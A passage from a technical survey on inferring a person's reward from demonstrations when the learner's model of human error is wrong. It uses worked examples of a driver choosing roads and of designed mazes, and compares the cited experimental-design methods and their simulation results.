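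Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how the reward is used afterwards. A tiny weight with the wrong sign does almost no harm on roads like those where the driver's choices were observed. It does much more harm if someone uses the reward to plan long journeys, or rescales it before adding it to other goals. Similarly, Hong and colleagues leave performance out of their bound because there are always environments that magnify a small reward error. In their simulations and in data from ten people, the reward error shrank steadily as the human model improved.

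### Options the person does not see

A human model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

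The distortion arises in the denominator of the softmax formula, which sums over the options the learner assumes the person considered. If the sum includes an option she did not know about, the learner treats her not choosing it as a rejection.

Freedman and colleagues found that this mistake is sometimes harmless. If the person would choose the same option from either set, and the learner is as likely to list too many options as too few, the average loss is exactly zero, because each harmful case is matched by one in which the learner benefits by the same amount. In simulations on four grids with randomly drawn sets, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake. The bad cases arose when the learner's set contained the best option and the person's did not. The loss was greatest when the person's set also contained options missing from the learner's. In the extreme case, the person picks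 the best option she knows, which is the worst one on the learner's list, and the learner infers the opposite of her true reward.

A small misunderstanding can distort the learned reward. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but she chose a long route that crossed lava. The learner's beliefs about the reward became less certain and badly wrong.

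Designed environments make this mistake more likely and remove the condition that makes it harmless on average. The learner built the maze and knows every route, but the person knows only the routes she has found, so the learner will tend to list too many options and seldom too few. Suppose the learner opens a wall to create the direct way to B from the introduction, which crosses a square that may be lava. If the square is ordinary floor, the direct way is worth 0.39 and the detour 0.31. The person knows the detour from earlier runs, doesn't notice the opening and walks the long way round. With a precision of 50, the learner expects this only 2.5 per cent of the time if the square is harmless, and almost always if it is lava. A single run therefore gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of lava. If she takes the detour twice more, the odds exceed 60,000 to 1, because the learner counts the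 three runs as separate decisions when all three happened because she hadn't noticed the opening.

Freedman and colleagues note that a mismatch is easy to detect when the person does something the learner's model rules out as impossible. Walking a known detour is always possible, so it gives the learner no warning that its model of the person is wrong.

### An error shared by every environment

None of these results covers a learner that chooses its environments one after another. Villin and colleagues address this case in an appendix, where they examine how much of their guarantee still holds if the demonstrator does not follow the assumed model.

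They assume that her behaviour fits the model perfectly, but for a slightly different reward. If her true weights are θ, there is a nearby set of weights θ′ such that in every available environment she acts as a softmax demonstrator with weights θ′ would. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task. The loss is then at most of the order of

(information gain) × (statistical error) + ε

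where ε is the most that the demonstrator herself loses, in any available environment, by following θ′ instead of θ. The proof is short. Since the demonstrations are exactly what the model predicts for θ′, all the earlier theorems apply to θ′ and the learner's estimate converges to it. What remains is the distance from θ′ to θ, and she already pays for that distance in her own behaviour. The learned reward ends up about as good as the demonstrator. In the words of Villin and colleagues, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

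Wrong precision is a special case. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of precision and reward, so a person with a true precision β′ looks to a learner that assumes β like someone whose weights are all multiplied by β′/β. The resulting bias is bounded by

ε ≤ (β′/β − 1)² · max θᵀHθ

where H is the Hessian of the optimal value in an environment and the maximum runs over the available environments. Because of the square, a precision that is 10 per cent off costs 1 per cent of the second factor, and one that is 20 per cent off costs 4 per cent. The second factor expresses how much behaviour would change if all the rewards grew in proportion. In a single choice between two options, it is largest when the model expects the better option about 92 per cent of the time. At a tie, scaling the rewards changes nothing, and near certainty it changes very little.

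The loss arises only because Villin and colleagues also value the right amount of randomness in behaviour. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which road is best, which agrees with the tolerance for wrong precision that Skalse and Abate proved.

"Nearby" is a strict condition in long tasks. The distance between θ and θ′ can be at most 1/R, where R grows with the precision and with the square of the demonstration's length. For a single choice with a precision of 2 and features of size 1, the distance can be up to 0.25. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, with 100 steps and a precision of 20, R is 202,000. If the weights have length 1, the precision can differ from the assumed value by at most about one part in 200,000. Such constants are usually far too cautious, so the result may hold at much larger distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

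The larger restriction is that a single θ′ has to explain her behaviour in every environment. Under this assumption, the choice of environments affects how fast the learner gets to θ′ but not where it ends up, so a designer could pick the strangest environments available without adding bias. But if people behave less reliably in unfamiliar environments, the assumption is false for the environments that designer would pick.

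Suppose a driver gives speed a weight of 1 and quiet a weight of 2. The learner assumes her precision is always 2, which is correct at home, but abroad it is 0.5. She takes the faster of two otherwise equal roads 88 per cent of the time at home and 62 per cent abroad. The learner would therefore infer a weight on speed of 1 from her choices at home and 0.25 from her choices abroad. No single reward explains both, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

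The problem can be worse when the data look consistent. Suppose that the roads at home differ only in speed and the roads abroad only in quiet. Abroad, she takes the quieter road 73 per cent of the time, and the learner, still assuming a precision of 2, infers a weight of 0.5 on quiet. Together with the weight of 1 on speed from home, this fits all her choices. More demonstrations make the learner more certain that speed matters twice as much to her as quiet, when the reverse is true. The error arises only when the learner combines the weights from the two environments, which it measured on different scales because she is less precise abroad.

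### Errors that fade with practice

Unfamiliarity, unlike a fixed bias, fades over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning to act well while the observer tries to infer the reward.

Their weakest assumption is that the person's average loss per step goes to zero in the long run. An observer can then identify the best action by assuming it is whatever the person did last. The observer cannot recover the whole reward, because someone may settle on the best action without ever revealing how much worse the others are. The observer can learn more from a person who follows the softmax model with a known precision but uses her own estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the truth. In that case, the observer can choose the reward for which the model's predicted action frequencies match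 those in her whole record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method goes to zero, because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record.

Their proofs concern a single episode in one environment, whereas a designer who looks for information keeps changing the environment. Suppose a person's total error over the first m runs in an environment is √m, a growth rate their assumption allows, and nothing she learns carries over to the next environment. For 100 runs in one environment, the total is 10, an average of 0.1 per run. If the designer spreads those runs over 25 environments, four in each, the total is 25 × 2 = 50, an average of 0.5. Real people carry over some of what they learn, so the true increase should be smaller.

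### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

A learner could also assume only a limit on how far people's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward, without modelling how they err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators. The learner is given a limit ε for each demonstrator and finds every reward under which that person's shortfall is at most ε. It then keeps only the rewards that satisfy the limits for all the demonstrators. The errors can be random or systematic, since only the total shortfall matters.

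Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator has a small enough ε and spends enough time on actions that nobody has shown before. They also prove that the method can come close to the set of rewards consistent with optimal behaviour, even if no single demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrators together rule out every seriously wrong reward. The usual softmax-based method lacks this property and can keep a constant error, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

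Their simulation resembles the problem of unseen options. A grid of 400 squares had 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about one portal and planned as if the others did not exist. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal behaviour under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With the softmax-based method, the loss hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

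Kim and colleagues fix one environment throughout, so their theorems do not cover a demonstrator whose error depends on the environment. The form of their constraint is easier to adapt than the assumption of Villin and colleagues, though. Because the reward is the same everywhere, a designer could limit the demonstrator's loss separately in each environment, with a looser limit in unfamiliar environments than in familiar ones. If a person always takes the quieter of two roads, and the roads differ in quiet by x, a limit of ε on the loss excludes every weight on quiet below −ε/x. An unfamiliar environment with twice the permitted loss therefore excludes the same weights as a familiar one if its roads differ twice as much in quiet.

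The designer still has to know ε for an environment where nobody has yet observed the person. If the limit is too low, the learner can exclude the true reward. If it is as large as the difference in value between the best and worst options, the learner excludes nothing. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. In a new environment, that requires a way to tell good rewards from bad ones without relying on the demonstrations.

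## Calculating when error cancels the gain

High leverage lets a learner estimate a reward from few demonstrations, but if the learner misjudges the demonstrator, part of the error remains no matter how many demonstrations it collects. Whether to use an informative but unfamiliar environment therefore depends partly on how many demonstrations there will be. A small example shows how to calculate the number at which this error cancels the gain.

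### One weight and two environments

The example is an illustration with invented numbers. A driver repeatedly chooses between two roads that differ only in how quiet they are, and the learner wants to know θ, the weight she gives to quiet. Option A is the quieter road, and x is the difference in quiet between the two, which is the leverage of the choice. She picks A with probability

P(A) = σ(β · x · θ + b)

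where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. With b = 0 this is the softmax formula for two options. The term b is a systematic lean, which pushes her towards one road whatever she prefers. A driver who follows the first sign she sees, and usually sees the sign for the busier road first, has a negative b. The learner assumes a precision of 1 and no lean.

The learner estimates θ by finding the value at which its model predicts the share of A choices it has observed. In log-odds, the model predicts x · θ, while the driver's behaviour approaches β · x · θ + b. The estimate therefore approaches β · θ + b/x, and its bias is

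(β − 1) · θ + b/x

The estimate also varies by chance. If p is the true probability of A, the share over n choices has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, and dividing by x converts log-odds into θ. The variance of the estimate is then about

1 / (n · x² · p · (1 − p))

This is the inverse of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a parameter. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) note in *Optimal experimental design* that the inverse gives the exact variance when the outcome depends linearly on the parameter and the noise is Gaussian. For choices, it approximates the variance more closely as n grows. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

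Suppose θ is 0.5. Near home the roads differ by x = 1, and the learner's model is correct (β = 1, b = 0). The driver takes the quieter road 62 per cent of the time, and the mean squared error is about 4.26/n. The designed environment is a foreign city where the roads differ by x = 3, but her precision there is β = 0.6 and her lean is b = −0.3. She takes the quieter road 65 per cent of the time, whereas the learner's model with the true θ would predict 82 per cent. The estimate approaches 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the bias is −0.3 and the mean squared error is about 0.49/n + 0.09.

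After 10 demonstrations the error is 0.43 at home and 0.14 abroad. After 200 it is 0.02 at home and 0.09 abroad. The two are equal when

n = (4.26 − 0.49) / 0.09

which is just under 42. The designed environment therefore wins up to about 41 demonstrations and loses after that. Both formulas are rough for small n, and keeping the next terms of the approximation moves the crossover into the mid-forties. The bias enters as a square, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations for which the designed environment stays ahead.

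The learner cannot detect the crossover from the foreign choices alone. A driver with θ = 0.2 and no errors would also take the quieter road 65 per cent of the time, so the wrong model fits perfectly. After 100 demonstrations the learner would report 0.2 with a standard error of 0.07, more than four standard errors from the true value. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) restates the general rule that, when the model is wrong, Bayesian inference settles on the parameter values whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real distribution of outcomes. Here that value is 0.2, and the divergence is zero.

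Mixing in familiar demonstrations helps less than one might expect. With equal numbers from both places, the estimate approaches 0.23, because the learner treats a choice abroad as more than five times as informative as one at home. A thousand choices at home give an error of 0.004, and adding a thousand choices abroad raises it about seventeenfold, to 0.07. The learner could compare separate estimates from the two places, but they would typically differ by two standard errors only after about 210 demonstrations in each.

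In this example, the bound that Hong and colleagues proved is loose by a factor of four or five. If θ is known to lie between 0 and 1, the bound limits the squared error with unlimited foreign demonstrations to 0.41, but the actual squared error is 0.09.

### Varying the case

The break-even point depends on the kind of error as well as its size. The table holds θ at 0.5 and leverage abroad at 3, and compares each case with the familiar roads.

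| Driver abroad | Learner assumes | Bias | Mean squared error | Designed environment wins up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.6, b = −0.3 | β = 1, b = 0 | −0.30 | 0.49/n + 0.09 | 41 |
| β = 0.6, b = 0 | β = 1, b = 0 | −0.20 | 0.54/n + 0.04 | 92 |
| β = 1, b = −0.3 | β = 1, b = 0 | −0.10 | 0.62/n + 0.01 | 363 |
| β = 0.6, b = −0.3 | β = 0.7, b = −0.2 | −0.12 | 0.99/n + 0.014 | 230 |
| β = 0.6, b = −0.3 | β = 0.6, b = −0.3 | 0 | 1.35/n | no limit |

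More leverage reduces the bias from a lean, because b is divided by x. If the roads differed by 6 instead of 3, that bias would halve. More leverage doesn't reduce the bias from a misjudged precision, (β − 1) · θ, because that term doesn't contain x. The two errors can also cancel, but a lean of +0.6 would remove the bias only for a driver with θ = 0.5.

If the learner knows β and b, the designed environment gives a lower error than the familiar one at every n, even though the driver makes just as many mistakes. Its error is 1.35/n, less than a third of the familiar environment's. The learner's ignorance of the driver's mistakes is therefore what limits the designed environment. Even rough knowledge helps, because a learner whose estimates of β and b are each off by 0.1 can use more than five times as many demonstrations before the familiar roads give the lower error.

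Sometimes the familiar environment has no leverage. The driver would take the lane to the parents' village whatever the value of θ, so no number of demonstrations there can improve on the learner's prior guess. With plenty of demonstrations, the designed environment is then worse only if its bias exceeds the error of that guess. Guessing 0 for the driver's weight gives a squared error of 0.25, and demonstrations abroad reduce it to 0.09. If the learner already knows her weight to within 0.2, its squared error is at most 0.04, and it would do better to keep its guess.

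The answer changes again if the designer needs to know only whether the driver prefers quiet roads, not how strongly. The learner can then go by the majority of her choices. She takes the quieter road slightly more often abroad than at home, so the designed environment is better at every n. After 41 choices, the majority is wrong about 5 per cent of the time at home and 3 per cent abroad. In the long run, a lean toward the busier road can reverse the majority, though lower precision alone cannot. With the numbers above, a driver whose weight is between 0 and 0.17 will mostly take the busier road abroad, and more demonstrations will only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion that she dislikes quiet. If her weight is between 0.17 and about 0.37, she will mostly take the quieter road abroad, but by a smaller margin than at home.

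A designer can also choose an environment between the two extremes. Suppose that each extra unit of leverage lowers the driver's precision by 0.2 and adds 0.15 to her lean towards the busier road, which gives the earlier figures at x = 1 and x = 3. With 41 demonstrations, the error is about 0.10 at both ends but 0.055 at x = 1.7. With 200 demonstrations, the best leverage falls to about 1.25, where the error is 0.017, slightly lower than the 0.021 at home.

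If her errors grow smoothly from zero as the environment changes, some departure from the familiar always helps. A small step of size s reduces the variance roughly in proportion to s, while the squared bias grows only with s². But if any change breaks a habit, so that her precision drops as soon as one wall moves, a small step adds the full bias and barely reduces the variance. The best choice is then either the familiar environment or a large step away from it.

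### Experimental design with a wrong model

The best leverage falls as demonstrations accumulate, and statisticians had earlier found the same pattern. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, considered an experimenter who fits a straight line over an interval from −1 to 1 when the true relationship is slightly curved. If the relationship were straight, measurements as far apart as possible would give the best estimate of its slope. Their spacing plays the role that leverage plays for the driver. But the further out the experimenter measures, the worse a straight line fits the true relationship.

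Box and Draper describe a design by c, the mean squared distance of its points from the centre of the interval. For designs placed symmetrically around the centre, the average squared error over the interval, in units of the sampling error, is

1 + 1/(3c) + a² · [(c − 1/3)² + 4/45]

The terms before the bracket are the variance, which falls as the points spread out. The bracket is the bias, and a is the size of the curvature relative to the sampling error. Bias is smallest at c = 1/3, a typical distance of 0.58, which results from spreading the points evenly over the interval.

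Minimizing variance alone would spread the points without limit, while minimizing bias alone would put them at a distance of 0.58. The best distance is 0.62 if variance and bias contribute equally at the best design, and only 0.72 even if variance contributes four times as much as bias. Box and Draper concluded that if an experimenter has to ignore one of them, "it might be better to ignore sampling variation rather than to ignore bias". Because a grows with the square root of the number of observations, taking about six times as many observations moves the best distance from 0.72 to 0.62.

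These figures depend on a judgment about what is typical. Box and Draper argue that a sensible experimenter chooses a model whose bias over the region of interest is no larger than the sampling error. The foreign city fails this condition from the sixth demonstration on, when the squared bias exceeds the variance.

To use the formula, the experimenter has to know the size of the curvature but not its direction. *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes* (Draper and Guttman, 1992) treats the missing terms as random, with a variance that the experimenter has to guess. Its best design contracts as the number of runs n grows, with c proportional to n to the power −1/3, so eight times as many runs halve c. For two factors and four runs, with a region of interest of radius 1, the points should lie about 1.04 from the centre when the variance of the missing terms is small and 0.71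 when it is ten times as large. Points on or beyond the boundary of the region are appropriate only when the bias is quite low.

Another option is to limit the bias. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) minimises variance subject to a bound on the worst bias that a class of alternative models could cause, and also minimises the worst bias subject to a bound on variance. Designs that minimise variance alone put all their measurements at as few points as possible and do badly when the model is wrong. Under the smooth assumption above, a designer who will accept a bias of at most 0.1 could use roads with a leverage of up to 1.5. The designer would not have to fix the number of demonstrations in advance, and with 41 the error would be about 0.057, close to the best possible.

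Some of this literature relies on a convention that doesn't suit human demonstrators. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) lets the experimenter weight bias against variance with a single number between 0 and 1, but it assumes that the largest possible model error shrinks as the sample grows, which keeps the two kinds of error comparable. A driver's tendency to favour the first sign doesn't shrink when the learner plans to watch more choices, so any fixed weighting will be wrong for either small or large samples.

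*Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) disputes the priority that Box and Draper gave to bias, because bias becomes negligible beside variance when the estimator is consistent, as weighted least squares is here. The argument works in regression because the experimenter wants to know the response itself, and the bias comes from fitting the wrong curve to correct measurements. In reward identification, the driver's errors distort the response. However accurately the learner measures the 65 per cent, reweighting the observations will not turn it into the 82 per cent that an error-free driver would have produced.

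Box and Draper's second requirement is easier to carry over. Among the designs with a small error, the experimenter should pick one that is likely to expose a wrong model. A single foreign junction cannot do that, because one weight can always reproduce one share of choices. Suppose the learner also offers the driver a pair of foreign roads that differ by only 1, and her precision and lean are the same there. The estimate from those choices then approaches 0 instead of 0.2. An estimate that changes with leverage reveals the lean, and the learner can work out from the two shares that b is −0.3. The learner cannot recover β this way, because β and θ affect foreign choices only through their product, β · θ, which is 0.3. To separate them, it needs information from outside that environment.

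### Bayesian design when the model gathers its own data

In Box and Draper's setting the experimenter chooses where to measure, whereas Bayesian experimental design uses a model to choose, usually by maximising expected information gain. The same model is then used to interpret the results. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues warn in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that this makes the approach especially sensitive to a wrong model. The calculation includes uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about whether the model is right, so an adaptive procedure can keep making similar measurements and produce a poor dataset. In linear regression, the expected information gain about the coefficients is always highest at the extremes of the input range, whatever the prior. The procedure therefore takes no measurements in the middle, where they could show that the relationship is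 not a straight line.

The learner in the example behaves the same way. Under its model, the error would be 0.74/n from foreign choices and 4.26/n from choices at home, so it would choose the foreign city every time and never collect the familiar choices that contradict its model.

Rainforth and colleagues also distinguish the model used to gather the data from the one used to analyse them. In theory, gathering data with a wrong model doesn't mislead a later Bayesian analysis that uses a correct one. For example, if someone later learns the driver's β and b, the same record of her foreign choices yields an error of 1.35/n. Rainforth and colleagues add that in practice the later model will be wrong too, and that the way the data were gathered affects how much this matters.

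Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, replace the usual criterion with expected generalised information gain, which can be negative. It averages over data from the true process, but the learner still updates with its own wrong model. In the unfamiliar maze described earlier, the learner expected wrong turns 1 per cent of the time, but the real rate was 25 per cent. The generalised gain of a run is therefore −0.67 bits instead of the predicted 0.92, so on average the learner would be better off not observing it. If the learner expects 1 per cent, the gain is negative whenever the real rate is above about 15 per cent.

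Calculating when error cancels the gain requires the true process, which the designer doesn't know. Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible alternatives, or calculating how fast the gain changes as the model departs from the assumed one. They also propose a separate criterion for choosing experiments that would reveal the discrepancy. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* shows that under misspecification the designs ranked most informative can amplify bias and give confident but wrong conclusions. Some standard axioms also fail, including Blackwell monotonicity, the principle that an experiment is never worse than a noisier version of itself. According to the same paper, the generalised gain doesn't obey such axioms either.

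### Methods that change the update or the choice of design

Several recent methods try to account for the possibility that the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the design problem as a game. The designer picks a policy for choosing experiments, and an imagined adversary then changes the process that generates parameters and data to make the experiments as uninformative as possible. The adversary must keep the average KL divergence between its process and the designer's model within a limit, but because the limit applies to the average, it can concentrate its changes on the most informative experiments.

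The solution is to score experiments with a more conservative measure of information, and to update by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior. A larger budget means a smaller α. At α = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian design, and as α approaches 0, the value of every experiment does too. Abdulsamad and colleagues regard α, like the prior, as a modelling choice the designer makes before seeing data.

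For the driver, this would correct the false confidence but not the bias. With α = 0.1, the standard error after 100 foreign choices rises from 0.07 to 0.22, which puts the true weight well within two standard errors of the estimate. With a flat prior, however, the estimate remains at 0.2, because raising a likelihood to a power doesn't move its peak. Applying the same α to choices at home and abroad doesn't change their relative influence either. A learner would have to discount unfamiliar choices more than familiar ones, so it would need to know which choices are unfamiliar.

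*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function, which can give little weight to observations that look contaminated. It uses the same loss to choose the next experiment and to learn from it. A learning rate sets how far each observation moves the learner's beliefs. If the loss is the ordinary negative log-likelihood, the learning rate is again the power α to which the likelihood is raised.

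They tested the method on four problems, each with a correct model, with outliers in the data and with the wrong noise distribution. The results depended on the problem:

- In a drug-concentration study with five measurements, the new method learned more slowly than standard Bayesian design when the model was correct. It often did best when the model was wrong, including a case where half the observations could be outliers.
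- In a search for two hidden signal sources, it did better with outliers. With the wrong noise distribution, which was close to the true one, standard design still used the data effectively.
- In the problem closest to reward identification, the learner inferred an agent's preferences from ten choices between pairs of baskets of goods. The version with a power of 0.6 had low error in all three conditions.

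The fourth problem, a linear regression, gave broadly similar results for most methods, all of which chose measurements at the extremes. Loss functions that discount outliers need a smooth likelihood, which the basket problem doesn't have, so only the power version could be used there. The value of the power also matters. In the drug study, a power of 0.2 made predictions worse as data accumulated under a wrong model. Barlas and colleagues say there is still no way to choose the learning rate for experimental design. Discounting surprising observations also helps only when most of the data are sound, whereas the driver's foreign choices all come from the same shifted distribution and none of them looks odd.

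Overstall and colleagues keep the loss function but use one model to simulate possible results and another for the analysis. The simulation model, or "designer distribution", should be more flexible than the analysis model and need not be useful for anything else. For a curve-fitting experiment, they suggest a distribution in which every setting has its own unrelated average. For the driver, the equivalent would be a simulated person whose choice probability in each new city can differ from the softmax prediction. A learner that planned with this simulated person would no longer assume that foreign choices are reliable. Barlas and colleagues object that the learner then expects data from one model but learns as if they came from another. The separation still seems reasonable here, because a designer may well know that people choose worse abroad without knowing in what way.

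Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, change only the choice of experiment, not the update. They split the prediction error into the error of the best model in the assumed family, the distance of the fitted model from that best one, and an interaction between the two, which can raise or lower the total. Suppose a straight line is fitted to a curve. The two errors partly cancel where the fitted line and the curve lie on the same side of the best possible line, and add up where the best line lies between them. Further data from places where the errors add up reduce this compounding by pulling the fit back towards the best line. Tang et al. call such data de-amplifying.

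Tang and colleagues' rule multiplies expected information gain by two factors, one favouring experiments that resemble the conditions of later use and one favouring experiments that de-amplify error. Since nobody knows the best model in advance, they train a stand-in that fits the data so far but differs from the current estimate. When they fitted a line to a quadratic curve, in a test like Box and Draper's, combining information gain with resemblance did better than standard design and random choice, and adding the de-amplification factor improved the results further. The full rule was also best in a source-location task and a drug study. In both, the data it chose resembled the conditions of later use less than any other method's did, so resemblance alone cannot account for its success. Tang and colleagues concede that the three properties are entangled, so adjusting one setting affects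 the others, and that they don't know how tight their theoretical bound is.

In the comparison by Barlas and colleagues, however, two of whom also worked on the method, its error in the misspecified drug study was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it out of the main plot. The two papers used different kinds of misspecification and different measures of error, so the results don't contradict each other, but a method that copes with a missing curve may not cope with outliers.

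Representative data pose a further difficulty for reward identification. Tang and colleagues want to predict the outcomes themselves, so it makes sense to collect data under the conditions where the predictions will be used. By the same reasoning, a designer who wants a reward for planning routes in the foreign city would watch the driver there. That would give good predictions of which roads she takes, including those she takes only because she saw the sign first. But familiar roads with a little more leverage would be better for learning which roads she likes, even if nobody ever plans a route there.

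## Simulated demonstrators in designed environments

The driver's error rates abroad were invented, and an experiment with a real driver could not easily replace them, because nobody knows the true weight she gives to quiet. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the reward, has a program act on it, and measures how far the learner's estimate is from the true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give this as their reason for simulating people in *Human irrationality*. To infer people's true rewards from their behaviour, an experimenter would already need a correct account of the errors people make. Simulations also supply most of the evidence that designing environments works.

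### Choosing a maze by regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues begin with the loss from using a policy π in environment T when the true reward is R, which is the best possible value minus the value that π achieves. Since the learner doesn't know R, it averages this loss over its current beliefs about the reward. The average is the policy's Bayesian regret. The best hedge in an environment is the policy with the lowest regret, and the learner picks the environment where that regret is highest:

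max over T of [ min over π of E( V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ) ]

The inner step simplifies because value is linear in the reward. The policy that best hedges across the rewards the learner still considers possible is the one that is optimal for their average. If the highest regret is zero, that average reward already leads to the best behaviour in every available environment, and the learner can stop.

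Suppose the learner in the three-goal maze knows that A and C are goals and thinks there is an even chance that B is too. In the open maze, the best hedge is to go left to A, which is optimal under both hypotheses, so the regret is zero. With the left-hand corridor closed, C is worth 0.28, and B is worth 0.39 if it is a goal, or 0.19 on average, so the best hedge is to walk straight to C. The regret is then 0.105 if B is a goal and zero if it isn't, an average of about 0.05. If the learner closes every corridor, the regret returns to zero because no policy earns anything. Of these three layouts, the learner would pick the one with only the left-hand corridor closed.

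In each round of the full method, the learner samples rewards from its beliefs, searches for the maze with the highest regret for that sample, watches the demonstrator there, and updates its beliefs with the softmax formula. The reward stays the same when the walls move, so the learner can multiply the probabilities of all the runs so far, calculating each one for the maze where it took place. The learner doesn't have to try every maze, because it can set the walls square by square, repeatedly choosing whatever raises the regret most.

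Kleine Buening and colleagues showed the learner two runs in each maze. After three rounds it had found all three goals and all the lava strips. A learner that watched the same maze three times found only the nearest goal. Random mazes, in which each square was blocked with probability 0.3, also failed to reveal all the goals, and some trapped the demonstrator. In a second layout, Kleine Buening and colleagues ruled out such blockages and tried eight random mazes in a row, but the demonstrator's best route led to the same goal each time.

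### Results beyond the grid

In larger problems the learner cannot keep a full set of beliefs, so a second version of the method estimates one reward from each environment separately and another from all of them together. It then picks the environment where the combined estimate does worst when judged by the separate ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it on a continuous maze, where the demonstrator collects targets, and on four simulated bodies that hop, run, swim or walk on four legs. They varied the walls of the maze, and the gravity and body shape in the other tasks. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, and every method was given 50 runs.

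The table gives the average scores, first in the demonstration environments and then in the unseen test environments. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the demonstrator. The last column shows the best of three methods that imitate behaviour without inferring a reward.

| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | One fixed environment | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
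| Continuous maze | 68 / 71 | 52 / 53 | 33 / 52 | 20 / 22 |
| Hopper | 63 / 52 | 59 / 56 | 38 / 34 | 61 / 53 |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 40 / 35 | 40 / 40 | 29 / 16 | −12 / −6 |
| Swimmer | 80 / 69 | 45 / 53 | 40 / 44 | 124 / 130 |
| Ant (four legs) | −71 / −86 | −73 / −95 | −73 / −97 | 69 / 75 |

Designing the environments clearly helped in the maze, although there were only five runs and the standard errors in the demonstration environments were between 4 and 9 points. More demonstrations in the fixed maze didn't close the gap. For the hopper and the runner, several environments were better than one, but it made little difference whether the learner chose them or drew them at random.

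On the swimmer, design beat the other ways of learning a reward, but copying the demonstrator's actions scored 124, better than the demonstrator itself. The same stroke evidently works under many kinds of gravity and body shape, so knowing the reward brought no benefit. On the four-legged walker, every reward-learning method did far worse than random behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues had expected trouble because their inference method was known to fail on the standard version of that task, and choosing better environments did not fix this. So design is worth the effort only if the inference method works and the best behaviour changes from one environment to another.

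### Choosing by information

Villin and colleagues compared their rule, which calls for demonstrations in the environment where the information gain is largest, with the regret method and with cycling through the environments. Their simulated demonstrator followed the softmax model with a precision of 20, and each round was one run of 100 steps.

Villin and colleagues first used sets of ten artificial environments with 20 states each. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, the choice of environment made no difference. When the environments differed from each other by about the same amount, the rule used them all about equally. The rule helped most in uneven sets, where it concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on one that was unlike the rest. After 100 runs, they tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments with random transitions.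 The table shows the loss in the worst of these, in hundredths of a unit of value.

| Method | Trained on an evenly diverse set | Trained on an uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regret | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

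In the evenly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from using more than one environment at all, and the regret method did slightly worse than simple cycling. In the uneven sets, using a third of the budget for the warm-up that the proofs require raised the loss by roughly 15 per cent.

The gap was wider in a maze task with 49 squares, three goals and 100 layouts, from nearly empty to heavily walled. With the information rule, the learner needed 20 runs to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The rule also did better than cycling with sets of 5 or 20 mazes. Its advantage depends on choosing each maze as learning proceeds. A version that fixed the whole sequence in advance did worse than cycling, so a designer who has to schedule all the sessions beforehand can't count on that advantage.

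### Mazes with no way to a goal

Villin and colleagues walled off every goal in about a third of the mazes in the set. Their rule often chose these mazes because the softmax demonstrator there picks at random among the four moves and waiting, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

In their mazes, a goal gives a reward for each step spent waiting on it. With a precision of 20, a demonstrator that reached a square with a reward of 0.1 per step would stay there about nine steps in ten, instead of one in five. If the model is right, a long run without such lingering is strong evidence against a reward of that size on any square the demonstrator visited several times.

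A person shut in a maze would probably test the walls for a while, then stop and wait for the session to end. Neither behaviour is random. Ten steps of standing still on one square would favour a reward of 0.1 there over no reward by odds of about four million to one, so the learner would infer a goal where the person gave up. If the person could see the real goal behind a wall and waited beside the wall, the inferred goal would be next to the real one and the mistake would be hard to spot.

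A designer could tell people to report unsolvable mazes, or could remove these mazes from the set. Villin and colleagues give no results for a set without them, so it isn't clear how much of the fivefold saving would remain. Some probably would, since the rule also beat cycling in the uneven artificial sets, which contained no such mazes.

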